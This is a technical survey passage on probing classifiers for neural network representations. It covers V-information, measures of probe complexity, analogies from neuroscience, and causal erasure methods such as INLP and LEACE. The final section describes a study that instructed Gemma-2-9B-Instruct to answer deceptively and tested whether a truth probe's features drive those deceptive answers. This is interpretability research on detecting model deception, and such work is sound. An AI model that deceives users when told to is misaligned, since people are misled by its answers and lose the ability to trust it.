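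The choice of predictor family determines which invertible recodings $g$ of a representation $R$ leave its V-information unchanged. If the family contains $f \circ g^{-1}$ for every predictor $f$ in it, the recoding cannot lower V-information, because $f \circ g^{-1}$ has the same loss on $g(R)$ as $f$ has on $R$. If the family also contains every $f \circ g$, the recoding cannot raise V-information either. For linear probes with unlimited weights, V-information is therefore the same after any invertible linear map. If the length of the weight vector is limited, rotations still leave V-information unchanged, but rescaling can change it. For the family of all predictors, V-information is mutual information, which stays the same under every invertible recoding.

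A neutral observer, who considers every way of assigning labels to vectors equally likely, would find encrypted text exactly as easy as plain text, because a recoding only renames the vectors and leaves all assignments equally likely. This observer also can't generalize, because the label of one vector is no evidence about the label of any other. To learn from examples, an observer has to expect some patterns more than others, so how easy a representation is depends on how well it fits those expectations.

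### One label in three representations

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the label be their product, $y = x_1x_2$. Its entropy is 1 bit. Compare three representations:

- A is $(x_1, x_2)$.
- B is $(x_1, x_2, z)$, where $z$ is a copy of $y$ whose sign is wrong 10 percent of the time.
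- C is $(x_1, x_2, 0.01y)$.

The first two activations determine $y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit for all three.

With only two labels, a linear probe needs a single score, $s = w \cdot r + b$, and gives $y = 1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its loss on an example is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = ys$ is positive if the probe favours the correct label. On A, the margins in the four equally likely cases are

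$$w_1+w_2+b, \quad -w_1-w_2+b, \quad -w_1+w_2-b, \quad w_1-w_2-b.$$

The margins add up to zero, so their average is zero. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, the average loss is at least the loss at a margin of zero, which is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. No linear probe does better than guessing with equal probabilities, so linear probes extract 0 bits from A.

By the same argument, weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ don't help with B or C, which leaves the weight $w_3$ on the third activation. On B, the average loss is

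$$0.9\log_2(1+e^{-w_3}) + 0.1\log_2(1+e^{w_3}).$$

The loss is lowest at $w_3 = \ln 9$, about 2.2, where the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to its prediction. The loss there is 0.47 bits, so the probe extracts 0.53 bits. On C the margin is $0.01w_3$, and the loss approaches zero as the weight grows, so linear V-information is 1 bit. At a weight of 1,000, the loss is below 0.0001 bits.

If the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2}$, is limited to 1, the best weight on the third activation is 1 for both B and C. The loss on B rises to 0.60 bits, so the probe extracts 0.40 bits. The margin on C is only 0.01, so the loss is 0.993 bits and the probe extracts 0.007 bits.

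An MLP can compute the product itself. Two hidden units that replace negative numbers by zero are enough:

$$y = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1-x_2) - 1.$$

The two terms add up to 2 if the signs agree and to 0 if they differ. Multiplying the result by a large enough constant brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The MLP can ignore the third activation, so it extracts 1 bit from each of the three representations.

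| Observer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, any weights | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Linear probe, weight vector no longer than 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.007 |
| MLP with at least two hidden units, any weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three representations, C is easiest for linear probes with unlimited weights and B is easiest for those with small weights, while MLPs do equally well on all three. C overtakes B when the limit on the weight vector reaches about 96, and the representations give no reason to choose a limit above or below that.

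How B and C compare also depends on the score used. The limited probe gets every label right on C but with almost no confidence, while on B it gets 90 percent right with more confidence. C therefore ranks above B on accuracy, even with the limit.

Counting the bits needed to transmit the labels gives yet another ranking for the neutral observer, who needs 1 bit for the label of each new vector and none for repeats. A and C have four possible vectors each, while B has eight because of the noise in $z$, so the total is 4 bits for A and C and 8 for B, which now comes last. With a small dataset, even this ranking would depend on how many of the vectors had already occurred, much as other codelength rankings can change with the amount of data.

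### Changes of scale

Multiplying the third activation in C by 100 removes the small number. This doesn't change what an unlimited linear probe extracts or the rank of its weights, but a probe with the limited weight vector now extracts 0.55 bits from C instead of 0.007, more than the 0.40 it extracts from B. Many researchers rescale every activation to the same spread before training a probe. If the probe penalizes large weights, this rescaling can change which representation is easiest to extract from.

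The scale of an activation is not arbitrary, because it helps determine how much the activation affects the next layer of the network, and rescaling discards this information. If the next layer's weight on the third activation is 1, the value $0.01y$ has little effect, but if the weight is 500, the effect is large. Rescaling also makes activations that vary only because of rounding errors as prominent as any other.

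Training can also limit the weights even when no one sets a limit. In C, the gradient for $w_3$ contains the factor 0.01, and any change in $w_3$ is multiplied by 0.01 again in its effect on the margin. Ordinary gradient descent therefore needs 10,000 times as many steps as it would if the activation were $y$ itself. An optimizer that equalizes the step sizes of different weights, such as Adam, reduces this factor to about 100. A probe trained for a fixed number of passes over the data may therefore behave like one with small weights, even if its family formally contains probes with very large ones.

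### Comparing two networks instead of training a probe

Pimentel and colleagues credit Saphra and Lopez with the idea that simple probes are useful because they may reveal whether information has a structure that "downstream consumers" of the representation can easily use. The quoted phrase is Pimentel and colleagues' own. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (published in 2019), were more sceptical of simple probes. They contrasted an informational view of encoding, which requires only that the information be present, with a structural view, which concerns how the representation arranges it. They thought a network might still encode a property that a linear probe fails to extract. But they also thought that a more complex probe obscures the amount of information, because its own architecture affects the score, and reveals nothing interpretable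 about the structure.

When a probe can read a word's tag from a recurrent layer but not from the embedding layer below it, the embedding may still encode the tag in a form that a recurrent layer can decode using its memory of earlier words. The probe has no such memory, so its failure on the embedding doesn't show that the tag depends on context.

Their alternative was to train a separate network to predict tags and compare its layers with layers of the same kind in a language model. They used SVCCA, which discards the directions in which each network's vectors vary least, then finds the most strongly correlated pairs of directions between the two networks. A probe with a hidden layer gave fairly stable results throughout the language model's training, even though the model was still improving. The SVCCA scores did change, and similarity to the part-of-speech network stabilized earlier than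 similarity to a network that predicted a text's topic.

This method requires choosing a second network instead of a probe, and that network's architecture and training also affect the result. Networks trained on shuffled labels were still somewhat similar to the language model. For topic, they were consistently more similar to it than the network trained on the real labels was. A positive score therefore doesn't by itself show that the two networks share the property.

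SVCCA also depends on scale. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, describe the method as unaffected by affine transformations (linear maps with an added constant). This is true of the step that finds correlations, but not of the preceding step as Saphra and Lopez describe it, which keeps only enough directions to account for 99 percent of the variance. In representation C, the activation $0.01y$ accounts for 0.005 percent of the variance, so that step removes it. After multiplication by 100, the same activation accounts for a third of the variance and is kept.

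### Why counting layers is not enough

The number of layers is a poor measure of a probe's simplicity, though researchers often use it. By Cybenko's universal approximation theorem, a probe with a single hidden layer can become arbitrarily powerful just by getting wider.

For a finite set of examples, the construction is short. Project all the vectors onto a randomly chosen direction, so that each has a position $t$ on a line. If the vectors are distinct, their positions will almost certainly be distinct too. A hidden layer can then compute

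$$f(t) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} a_j \max(0,\, t - t_j),$$

where $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ are the positions in increasing order. Each hidden unit adds a bend to the curve at one of these positions. The constant $c$ sets the value at the first position, $a_1$ then sets the value at the second, and so on. With $n-1$ hidden units, the probe can therefore give $n$ examples any labels whatsoever. "One hidden layer" describes both this lookup table and the two-unit MLP that multiplies two signs.

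Which of two probes is simpler can depend on whether we count weights or layers. With 1,000 activations and 45 tags, a linear probe has 45,000 weights, while an MLP with ten hidden units has 10,450. A small MLP can also be hard to train. For example, the parity of a secret subset of 100 bits depends only on how many of the selected bits are on, so a piecewise linear function of that number with at most 100 bends can represent it. An MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units can therefore compute the parity, but gradient descent may never find the right weights.

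### Families, trained probes and their biases

Measures of complexity can apply to a family of probes, the training settings, one trained probe, or the learning process. The table sorts the measures used in probing by which of these they apply to.

| Measure | What it describes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers or weights | Family | Architecture |
| Rademacher complexity | Family | Distribution of the data, number of examples |
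| Accuracy on shuffled labels | Training settings | Architecture, training procedure, representation |
| Rank | Trained linear probe | Its weight matrix |
| Nuclear norm | Trained linear probe | Its weight matrix, scale of the activations |
| Bits for the weights in the variational code | Trained distribution over weights | Prior |
| Online codelength minus final loss | Learning process | Labels, architecture, training procedure, division into blocks |

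A complex family of probes can contain a simple trained probe. With the variational code, for example, training reduced hidden layers of 1,000 units to a few dozen. V-information depends on the family but does not penalize the choice of predictor within it, so linear V-information is a full bit for C even though the probe needs weights in the hundreds.

*Pareto Probing* uses both kinds of measure in plots that look alike. When complexity is the nuclear norm, each point shows the accuracy and complexity of the same probe. When complexity is accuracy on shuffled labels, each point combines one probe's accuracy on the real task with how well another probe, trained with the same settings, memorized shuffled labels. A probe that can memorize well may have learned a very simple rule on the real task, but the plot would still show it as highly complex.

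Even among measures for trained probes, it is easy to choose a different observer from the intended one. Pimentel and colleagues equate a penalty on the squared nuclear norm with a Gaussian prior over the weights. A Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the squared nuclear norm only for matrices of rank one. If the singular values are 1 and 1, the sum of squares is 2 and the squared nuclear norm is 4. The two priors therefore penalise a probe by different amounts for using a second direction.

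A probe family's capacity, or how many labelings it can fit, also differs from its bias, or which labelings it can fit. Compare linear probes on $x_1$ and $x_2$ with linear probes on $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$. Both families have two weights and a constant, and each can fit 14 of the 16 possible labelings of the four inputs. The first family fails on $y$ and its opposite. The second fails on $x_2$ and its opposite, because $x_1x_2 \cdot x_1 = x_2$. The second family therefore extracts 1 bit about $y$ from representation A and nothing about $x_2$, whereas the first does the reverse.

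Shuffled labels can't reveal this difference, because both families memorize them equally well. Most people would find the family with the built-in product contrived, but ruling it out for that reason means preferring some functions over others before measuring anything. People who prefer linear probes likewise assume, as Pimentel and colleagues note, that the information lies in a Euclidean subspace. Pimentel and colleagues suggest studying a probe's bias towards real text by comparing their memorization measure with and without shuffled words. This detects a bias towards the patterns of real text, but it doesn't show whether the network has the same bias.

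### What Kolmogorov complexity does not settle

A possible way out is to allow every computer program as a probe and use the length of the shortest one. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K_U(T \mid R)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program, in programming language $U$, that outputs the labels when given the representations. It seems to depend on the language. But a program in one general-purpose language can run in another with the help of an interpreter, so for any two such languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

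$$|K_U(T \mid R) - K_V(T \mid R)| \leq c$$

for all labels and representations. This is the invariance theorem. The constant covers the length of the interpreters and doesn't grow with the data.

But for a particular dataset, the constant can be larger than any quantity one wants to measure. If the labels have a shorter program with representation X than with representation Y in language $U$, the theorem guarantees the same order in $V$ only when the program lengths in $U$ differ by more than $2c$. One can always design a language with a single instruction that outputs the part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank from BERT's vectors. In that language the tags appear very easy to extract from those vectors, which is consistent with the theorem.

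With enough data, the constant that depends on the choice of language becomes negligible per label, but so does the difference between lossless representations. Given unlimited time, a program that has only the sentences can compute the vectors by storing the network once and running it. A program that has only the vectors can run the network on one sentence after another until it finds the sentence that produced them. Each conversion adds a fixed length to the program, however many sentences there are. So in the limit where the choice of language no longer matters, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure ease of extraction any better than mutual information does.

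Real probing datasets are far from this limit. At 3.61 bits per word, the tags of the 203,762 English training words in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments take about 740,000 bits to encode without a representation. Encoding a network with 100 million 32-bit weights takes up to 3.2 billion bits, more than 4,000 times as many. A bound that allows for a difference this large cannot be used to determine which representation makes the tags easier to extract.

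Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for how long a program runs, and no algorithm can compute it in general. The invariance theorem doesn't apply to restricted families such as linear probes, which can't simulate other programs. On representation A, sending $n$ labels with a linear probe takes $n$ bits. With an MLP that has the right weights, it takes a fixed number of bits for the weights and almost none for the labels, so the difference grows with $n$ and no constant bounds it.

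### Explicit representation in philosophy and neuroscience

Philosophers had the same difficulty distinguishing explicit from implicit representation. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) proposed measuring explicitness by how much computation a creature needs to extract the information. The numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3,125" does. But someone who has memorized the powers of five can recall the value of the second expression almost immediately. Explicitness therefore depends on what a creature has learned and how its brain works, just as V-information depends on a family of predictors.

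Under Kirsh's strict criterion, information is fully explicit only if extracting it takes constant time. Hardly any sentence would then represent its meaning explicitly, because longer sentences generally take longer to understand. *Explicitness with psychological ground* instead treats explicitness as a matter of degree, but keeps a requirement on the structure of the representation. Steiner, in *Mental Explicitness*, adds that a representation in a system need not be a representation *for* the system, since most of the information that the visual system processes never becomes conscious or explicitly known. A probe can at best find a representation *in* a system.

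Neuroscientists had a more practical reason to discuss the question. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) asked how the brain recognises an object despite changes in its position, size and lighting. The signals from the eye already contain the necessary information, but it is "badly formatted". The neural responses to all possible images of one face form a curved surface in the space of neural activity. In the retina, the surfaces for different faces are tangled together like two crumpled sheets of paper, and no flat boundary can separate them. Later stages of visual processing flatten the surfaces and pull them apart.

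DiCarlo, Cox and their collaborators found that linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the activity of about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. More powerful classifiers hardly improved the result. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size that imitated the primary visual cortex, an early stage, so a limited observer could detect a large difference between the two stages.

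DiCarlo and Cox note that recognition can be described either as a complicated decision about the retinal image or as a series of transformations followed by a simple decision. They consider the difference largely one of terminology, but prefer the second description because a single neuron can compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. The same choice arises with the representations A and C, because an MLP on A computes the product that C already contains. Where we draw the line between representation and reader affects how easy we judge extraction to be, as the success of trainable one-hot vectors under the nuclear norm showed.

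*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) treats the complexity of the classifier and its number of training examples as things to correct for when comparing networks with brains, along with experimental limitations such as noise and the number of recording sites. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) include the regions that read the activity in their definition of representation. They say neural activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

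Many neuroscientists treat linear classifiers as stand-ins for these later regions. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against inferring from a classifier's success that the brain represents the information. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers because they can extract information that the brain could not use. Ritchie and colleagues think linear classifiers have the same fault, since they use whatever distinguishes the conditions. In one study they cite, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from brain scans of the primary visual cortex, but only 65 percent from scans of area V5/MT. Yet most neurons in V5/MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all.

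A classifier's failure is no more reliable than its success as evidence of what a brain region represents. In another study, classifiers applied to scans of a macaque brain region could not distinguish face identities, even though recordings from single neurons showed that the region strongly represented identity.

Some of these problems arise because brain scanners average over many neurons. A probe avoids them because it reads exactly the activations that the next layer of the network receives. But the next layer may combine those activations differently, and a linear probe is only a guess about how it does so. Ritchie and colleagues note that whether information counts as explicit depends on the procedure for reading it out. Without evidence about how the next layer reads the activations, a linear probe shows only what is explicit to a linear readout.

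### Whether a relative definition is enough

One could reply that ease is necessarily relative and that this is not a defect, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still a valid physical quantity. If a researcher states the probe family, the prior or the training procedure, the measure is exact and others can reproduce it. An engineer who plans to train a linear classifier on 1,000 examples only needs to know how easy the task is for that classifier.

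The reply is right about such cases, but V-information can't be converted between probe families as velocity can between reference frames. Someone who knows an object's velocity in one frame, and how the frames move relative to each other, can calculate it in any other. Linear V-information is 0 bits for $y$ in representation A, and it would also be 0 bits if the label were an unrelated coin toss, yet an MLP extracts 1 bit in the first case and 0 bits in the second. The result for one family gives at most a bound on the result for a larger or smaller one.

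The number of steps a computation takes depends on the machine, but the usual models of a conventional computer can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time. Whether a problem has a polynomial-time solution therefore doesn't depend on which of these models is used. Probing lacks a similar guarantee. Linear probes can't simulate MLPs, even with unlimited extra computation, so which properties count as "easy" depends on the choice of probe.

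Some comparisons hold across observers. B and C both contain A's two activations, so any observer that can ignore the third activation and already has the best predictor can extract at least as much from B or C as from A. This is true of MLPs and of linear probes with or without a limit on their weights. There is no such order between B and C. The advantage over A can also disappear when the observer has to learn the predictor, since the neutral observer needed 8 bits for B and only 4 for A.

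If ease of extraction is defined relative to an observer, researchers cannot say that one representation simply makes a property easier to extract than another. The claim "Layer 5 makes syntax more accessible than layer 2" is incomplete until they specify the observer, and two studies with different observers can correctly reach opposite conclusions. Researchers can check whether the ranking stays the same across observers, but the result covers only the observers they have tried. A relative definition also does not support direct inferences from the probe to the network. A property that is easy for a linear probe to extract may be hard for the component that reads the layer to extract, or the component may not use it. Justifying the inference requires evidence about what the network itself does with the representation, which no measure of ease for an outside observer can provide.

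## Causal influence of the property a probe reads

A network can encode a property that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They restricted the training data to sentences that shared one value of a property, such as verb tense, so the property couldn't help to tell the three answers apart. Probes on the trained networks still predicted the property well above chance in sentences where it varied.

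Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks took as input. In synthetic experiments, Ravichander and colleagues also let a property vary at random, with no relation to the answer, and the networks again encoded it well above chance. Training apparently does little to remove information that the task doesn't require. Measuring causal influence therefore requires changing the representation while the network is running.

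### Removing a property with repeated projections

The simplest change is to delete one direction. If $\hat{w}$ is a vector of length 1, such as the rescaled weights of a probe for a two-valued property, the edited representation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

This sets the component of $h$ along $\hat{w}$ to zero and leaves all perpendicular components unchanged. The old probe then gives every input the same score, but a new probe may find the property elsewhere in the representation. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes its directions, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing.

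Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used INLP to test for causal influence in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased a property from BERT's representations, let the rest of the network run on the edited vectors, and measured how well it still predicted words. Since deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they encode, they added two controls:

- They deleted the same number of random directions. Only damage beyond this level counts as evidence that the network uses the property.
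- They gave the network the correct labels after the erasure and retrained the part that reads them. If the erasure removed only the property, this should repair the damage.

Elazar and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions much more than deleting random directions did. Erasing information about phrase boundaries did no more harm than the random deletions, although a probe could predict these boundaries well. Across properties, a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much BERT depended on the property. Later layers could also make a property linearly decodable again after it was erased from an earlier one, so erasing a property at one layer may not keep the rest of the network from using it.

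### Erasure in a single step

INLP needs many rounds of training and has no guarantee of deleting as little as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a formula in *LEACE* (short for least-squares concept erasure). The formula rests on a simple condition. Linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the representations have the same average for every label:

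$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid t = 1] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid t = 2] = \dots = \mu.$$

One half of the proof takes only a line. Let $\ell(s, t)$ be the loss when a probe gives scores $s$ and the correct label is $t$, and suppose that the loss is convex in the scores, as cross-entropy is. The average loss is then at least the loss at the average score, so for any linear probe with weights $W$ and constants $b$,

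$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Wh + b,\, t) \mid t] \;\geq\; \ell(W\mu + b,\, t).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that outputs the same scores, $W\mu + b$, for every representation, so no linear probe can beat the best constant guess.

For a property with two values, projecting out one direction is enough to equalize the class averages. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two averages and $u$ the unit vector in the same direction. Projecting out $u$ changes the difference to $\delta - (\delta \cdot u)u$, which is zero. For a property with $k$ values, it is enough to project out at most $k-1$ directions. INLP usually removes more because a probe's weights generally don't point along the difference between the averages.

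LEACE chooses the linear edit that equalizes the averages while moving the representations by the smallest average squared distance. For a property coded as a number $z$, let $a$ be the vector of covariances between $z$ and each activation, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the edited representation is

$$r(h) = h - \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mathbb{E}[h])}{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}\; a.$$

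The covariance of $r(h)$ with $z$ is $a - a = 0$, and for a property with two values, zero covariance means equal averages.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. If the label is the product of the two random signs in the earlier representation, $(x_1, x_2)$, the representation's average is $(0, 0)$ for both labels. LEACE would therefore leave it unchanged, but an MLP can recover the label perfectly.

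The guarantee also applies only to convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose two labels are equally common and a representation has a single activation. The activation is always 0 for the first label. For the second, it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The activation averages 0 for both labels, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from it. But assigning activations below −0.5 to the second label and the rest to the first gives 87.5 percent accuracy.

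### Erasing correlated properties

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) criticize methods like INLP for treating a probe as a stand-in for the property it predicts. A probe trained to predict one property is likely to use features of correlated properties too, and Kumar et al. prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Erasing the features the probe uses may then leave some of the property behind and, in the worst case, destroy all the features that the network needs for its task.

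The choice of probe is not the only source of difficulty. Suppose a network classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Its representation is $(c, t)$, where $c$ is +1 if the review mentions the food and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Each variable takes its two values equally often, and $c$ and $t$ agree in 90 percent of reviews. The network's output depends only on $t$, and a researcher wants to test whether it uses $c$.

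The covariances of $c$ with the two activations are 1 and 0.8. The LEACE formula subtracts $c$ times the vector $(1, 0.8)$, which leaves

$$r(h) = (0,\; t - 0.8c).$$

The second activation shrinks to $0.2t$ in the reviews where $c$ and $t$ agree, and grows to $1.8t$ in the others. If the network's output is a logistic function of twice this activation, its loss rises from 0.18 to 0.67 bits. The researcher would wrongly conclude from this increase that the network relies on mentions of food.

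Any linear erasure of $c$ would alter $t$, because a linear probe can predict $c$ from $t$ with 90 percent accuracy. The controls from amnesic probing would not prevent the mistake in this example either. Random directions in a large representation would rarely be strongly related to $t$, so deleting them would do little damage. Giving the network the value of $c$ would completely repair the damage from erasing $c$, since a retrained layer could add $0.8c$ back to the second activation.

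The same edit also leaves $c$ recoverable by a nonlinear probe. The size of the second activation shows whether $c$ and $t$ agree, and its sign gives $t$, so a small MLP can compute $c$ without error. An erasure can therefore remove more than the target property and still leave that property recoverable.

### Training a new probe after the deletion

Many researchers delete only the direction their probe found, rather than using INLP. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests whether this removes the property in small networks with four layers and 128 activations per layer, trained on tasks whose correct internal state is known at every step. In the parity task, the network outputs whether the string so far contains an odd number of ones. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged, which gives six possible states. In the bracket task, it outputs how deeply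 the current position is nested. The networks included transformers, two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, a newer recurrent design.

After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent for a transformer on the bracket task and went from 98.7 to 98.8 percent for Mamba on parity. Across the three tasks, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. Deleting all the directions of a probe with several labels also made no difference.

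The effects on the networks' own performance are therefore hard to interpret. In the bracket task, the deletion reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, even though the nesting depth was still fully decodable. In the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by 0 to 4.9 percent, which a researcher might have taken as evidence that the networks don't use the property. Jiang explains both outcomes with an example in which a network stores a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, the deletion leaves $(0, y)$. A later layer that reads the first copy will fail, and one that reads the second will be unaffected, but the representation still contains $y$ in both cases.

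This example assumes a probe that uses only one copy. A probe with a penalty on large weights would weight both copies equally, and deleting its direction would remove both. Deleting the difference between the class averages would also remove both. This deletion always prevents linear probes trained with cross-entropy from decoding a two-valued property such as parity, at least on the data used to compute the averages. Deleting one direction can therefore be enough, and the experiments show only that a probe's weights are often the wrong direction to delete.

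Jiang then erased the properties with INLP, removing at most 100 directions, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random directions. The table gives averages over four runs, with losses as shares of the network's original above-chance accuracy.

| Task | Network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Loss, INLP | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
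| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 77.9% | 2.4% |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Permutations | Mamba | 97 | 22.2% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 98.1% | 2.1% |
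| Permutations | LSTM | 100 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutations | GRU | 100 | 34.9% | 85.3% | 2.8% |

Jiang concludes that the networks depend heavily on the representations that the probes read. The contrast with random directions is striking, but many of the erasures were incomplete. The LSTM trained on parity lost nearly all its accuracy after INLP deleted 100 of the 128 directions, yet a new probe still got 85.9 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Parity was still available, so by the standard that Jiang applies to single directions, this loss can't show that the network depends on parity. It may show only that the network depends on parity being in a particular format.

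The probe fell to chance in every run before the limit in only three rows: Mamba and Mamba-2 on parity, and Mamba-2 on permutations. Mamba-2 lost almost all of its performance on both tasks. Mamba's results varied widely, and in one run INLP made parity undecodable by removing 23 directions without reducing the network's performance. This happened at the last layer, which is followed only by a normalization step and the output layer. The nonlinear normalization may have made parity readable again, or the probe may have missed information that the output layer could use.

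The random deletions remove as many directions as INLP does, but may not remove as much of the activations' variation. A probe's direction can also carry so little variation that deleting it may have almost no effect. This can happen if a researcher rescales every activation to the same spread before training, then translates the weights back to the original scale, because activations that hardly vary then receive large weights. Jiang found this in Mamba-130M, a pretrained model with 768 activations per layer. The probe's direction for parity carried no more variation than a random one, and deleting it removed 0.02 percent of the accuracy above chance. Deleting 256 directions with INLP removed 89 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for random ones.

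### Changing the value instead of removing it

Erasure leaves a representation in which the property has no clear value, something the network may never have encountered in training. Other tests give the property a different value. With a linear probe for two labels, whose score is $w \cdot h + b$, one can reflect the representation across the boundary between them:

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{w \cdot h + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

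The new score is the negative of the old one, so the probe predicts the other label with the same confidence. An MLP probe has no single direction to reflect along, so researchers move the representation in small steps along the gradient of the probe's loss until the probe predicts the label they want.

Changing a property's encoded value allows a more specific prediction than erasing it, because the output should change in a particular way. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues altered BERT's representations to encode a word as inside or outside a relative clause. Whether the word is inside the clause determines which noun a later verb should agree with. BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs shifted in the direction that English grammar predicts. General damage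 to the network would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

These edits also depend on the probe. In the example with two copies, flipping the one that the probe reads turns $(y, y)$ into $(-y, y)$, a contradictory state that never occurs naturally. Activation patching avoids choosing a direction by replacing the whole vector with one that the network computed for another input. On parity, Jiang did this in the middle of a sequence at layer 22 of Mamba-130M and closed 97.5 percent of the gap between the outputs for the two inputs. But the whole vector carries every property encoded at that point, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of parity.

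Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They scored each intervention on its completeness, or how thoroughly it changes the intended property, and its selectivity, or how little it changes others. (Here selectivity describes the intervention, not a probe's tendency to memorize.) Their overall measure, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$:

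$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45, well below the ordinary average of 0.6, so a method can't make up for a low score on one with a high score on the other.

Every method Canby and colleagues tested became less selective as it became more complete. Nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones, and the more complete and reliable methods had larger effects on the models' behaviour. A small effect may therefore mean that the intervention was weak rather than that the model doesn't use the property. Canby and colleagues used further probes to check what an intervention had changed, so some of the uncertainty about probes also applies to their scores. When properties are correlated, as in the restaurant reviews, even the best linear erasure must lose some selectivity.

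### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

A probe's direction usually mixes many features, and only some of them may affect behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for whether a statement is true. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 (chance is 0.5).

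To take the probe apart, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Write $d_i$ for the directions, which they call features, and $f_i$ for how active each one is on a given input. The part of the probe's score that depends on the representation is then approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

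One ranking ordered 16,384 features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely feature $i$ aligns with the probe. A second ranking used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between answering "True" and "False". The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common, though this is more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

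They then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. For comparison, they also deleted the probe's whole direction.

| Deleted | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
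| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score more than three times as much as the features high in both rankings did, but flipped only half as many answers. Looking at a probe's weights is therefore a poor way to find out what the model uses.

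The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than the table supports. Deleting the whole probe direction flipped more answers than deleting any of the feature sets, so what the probe reads clearly has some effect. Alignment also ignores how active a feature is. A feature that points exactly along the probe but never turns on contributes nothing to the score, and deleting it changes nothing. The second row of the table accounts for activity, so its features are better candidates for what the probe reads, and deleting them had almost the same effect as deleting the whole direction. Tiwari and colleagues limit their negative result to rankings that ignore activity.

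The contrast was also weaker in a stricter test that chose the features on half of the statements and measured their effects on the other half. Features high in both rankings flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and an equal number of features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5 percent.

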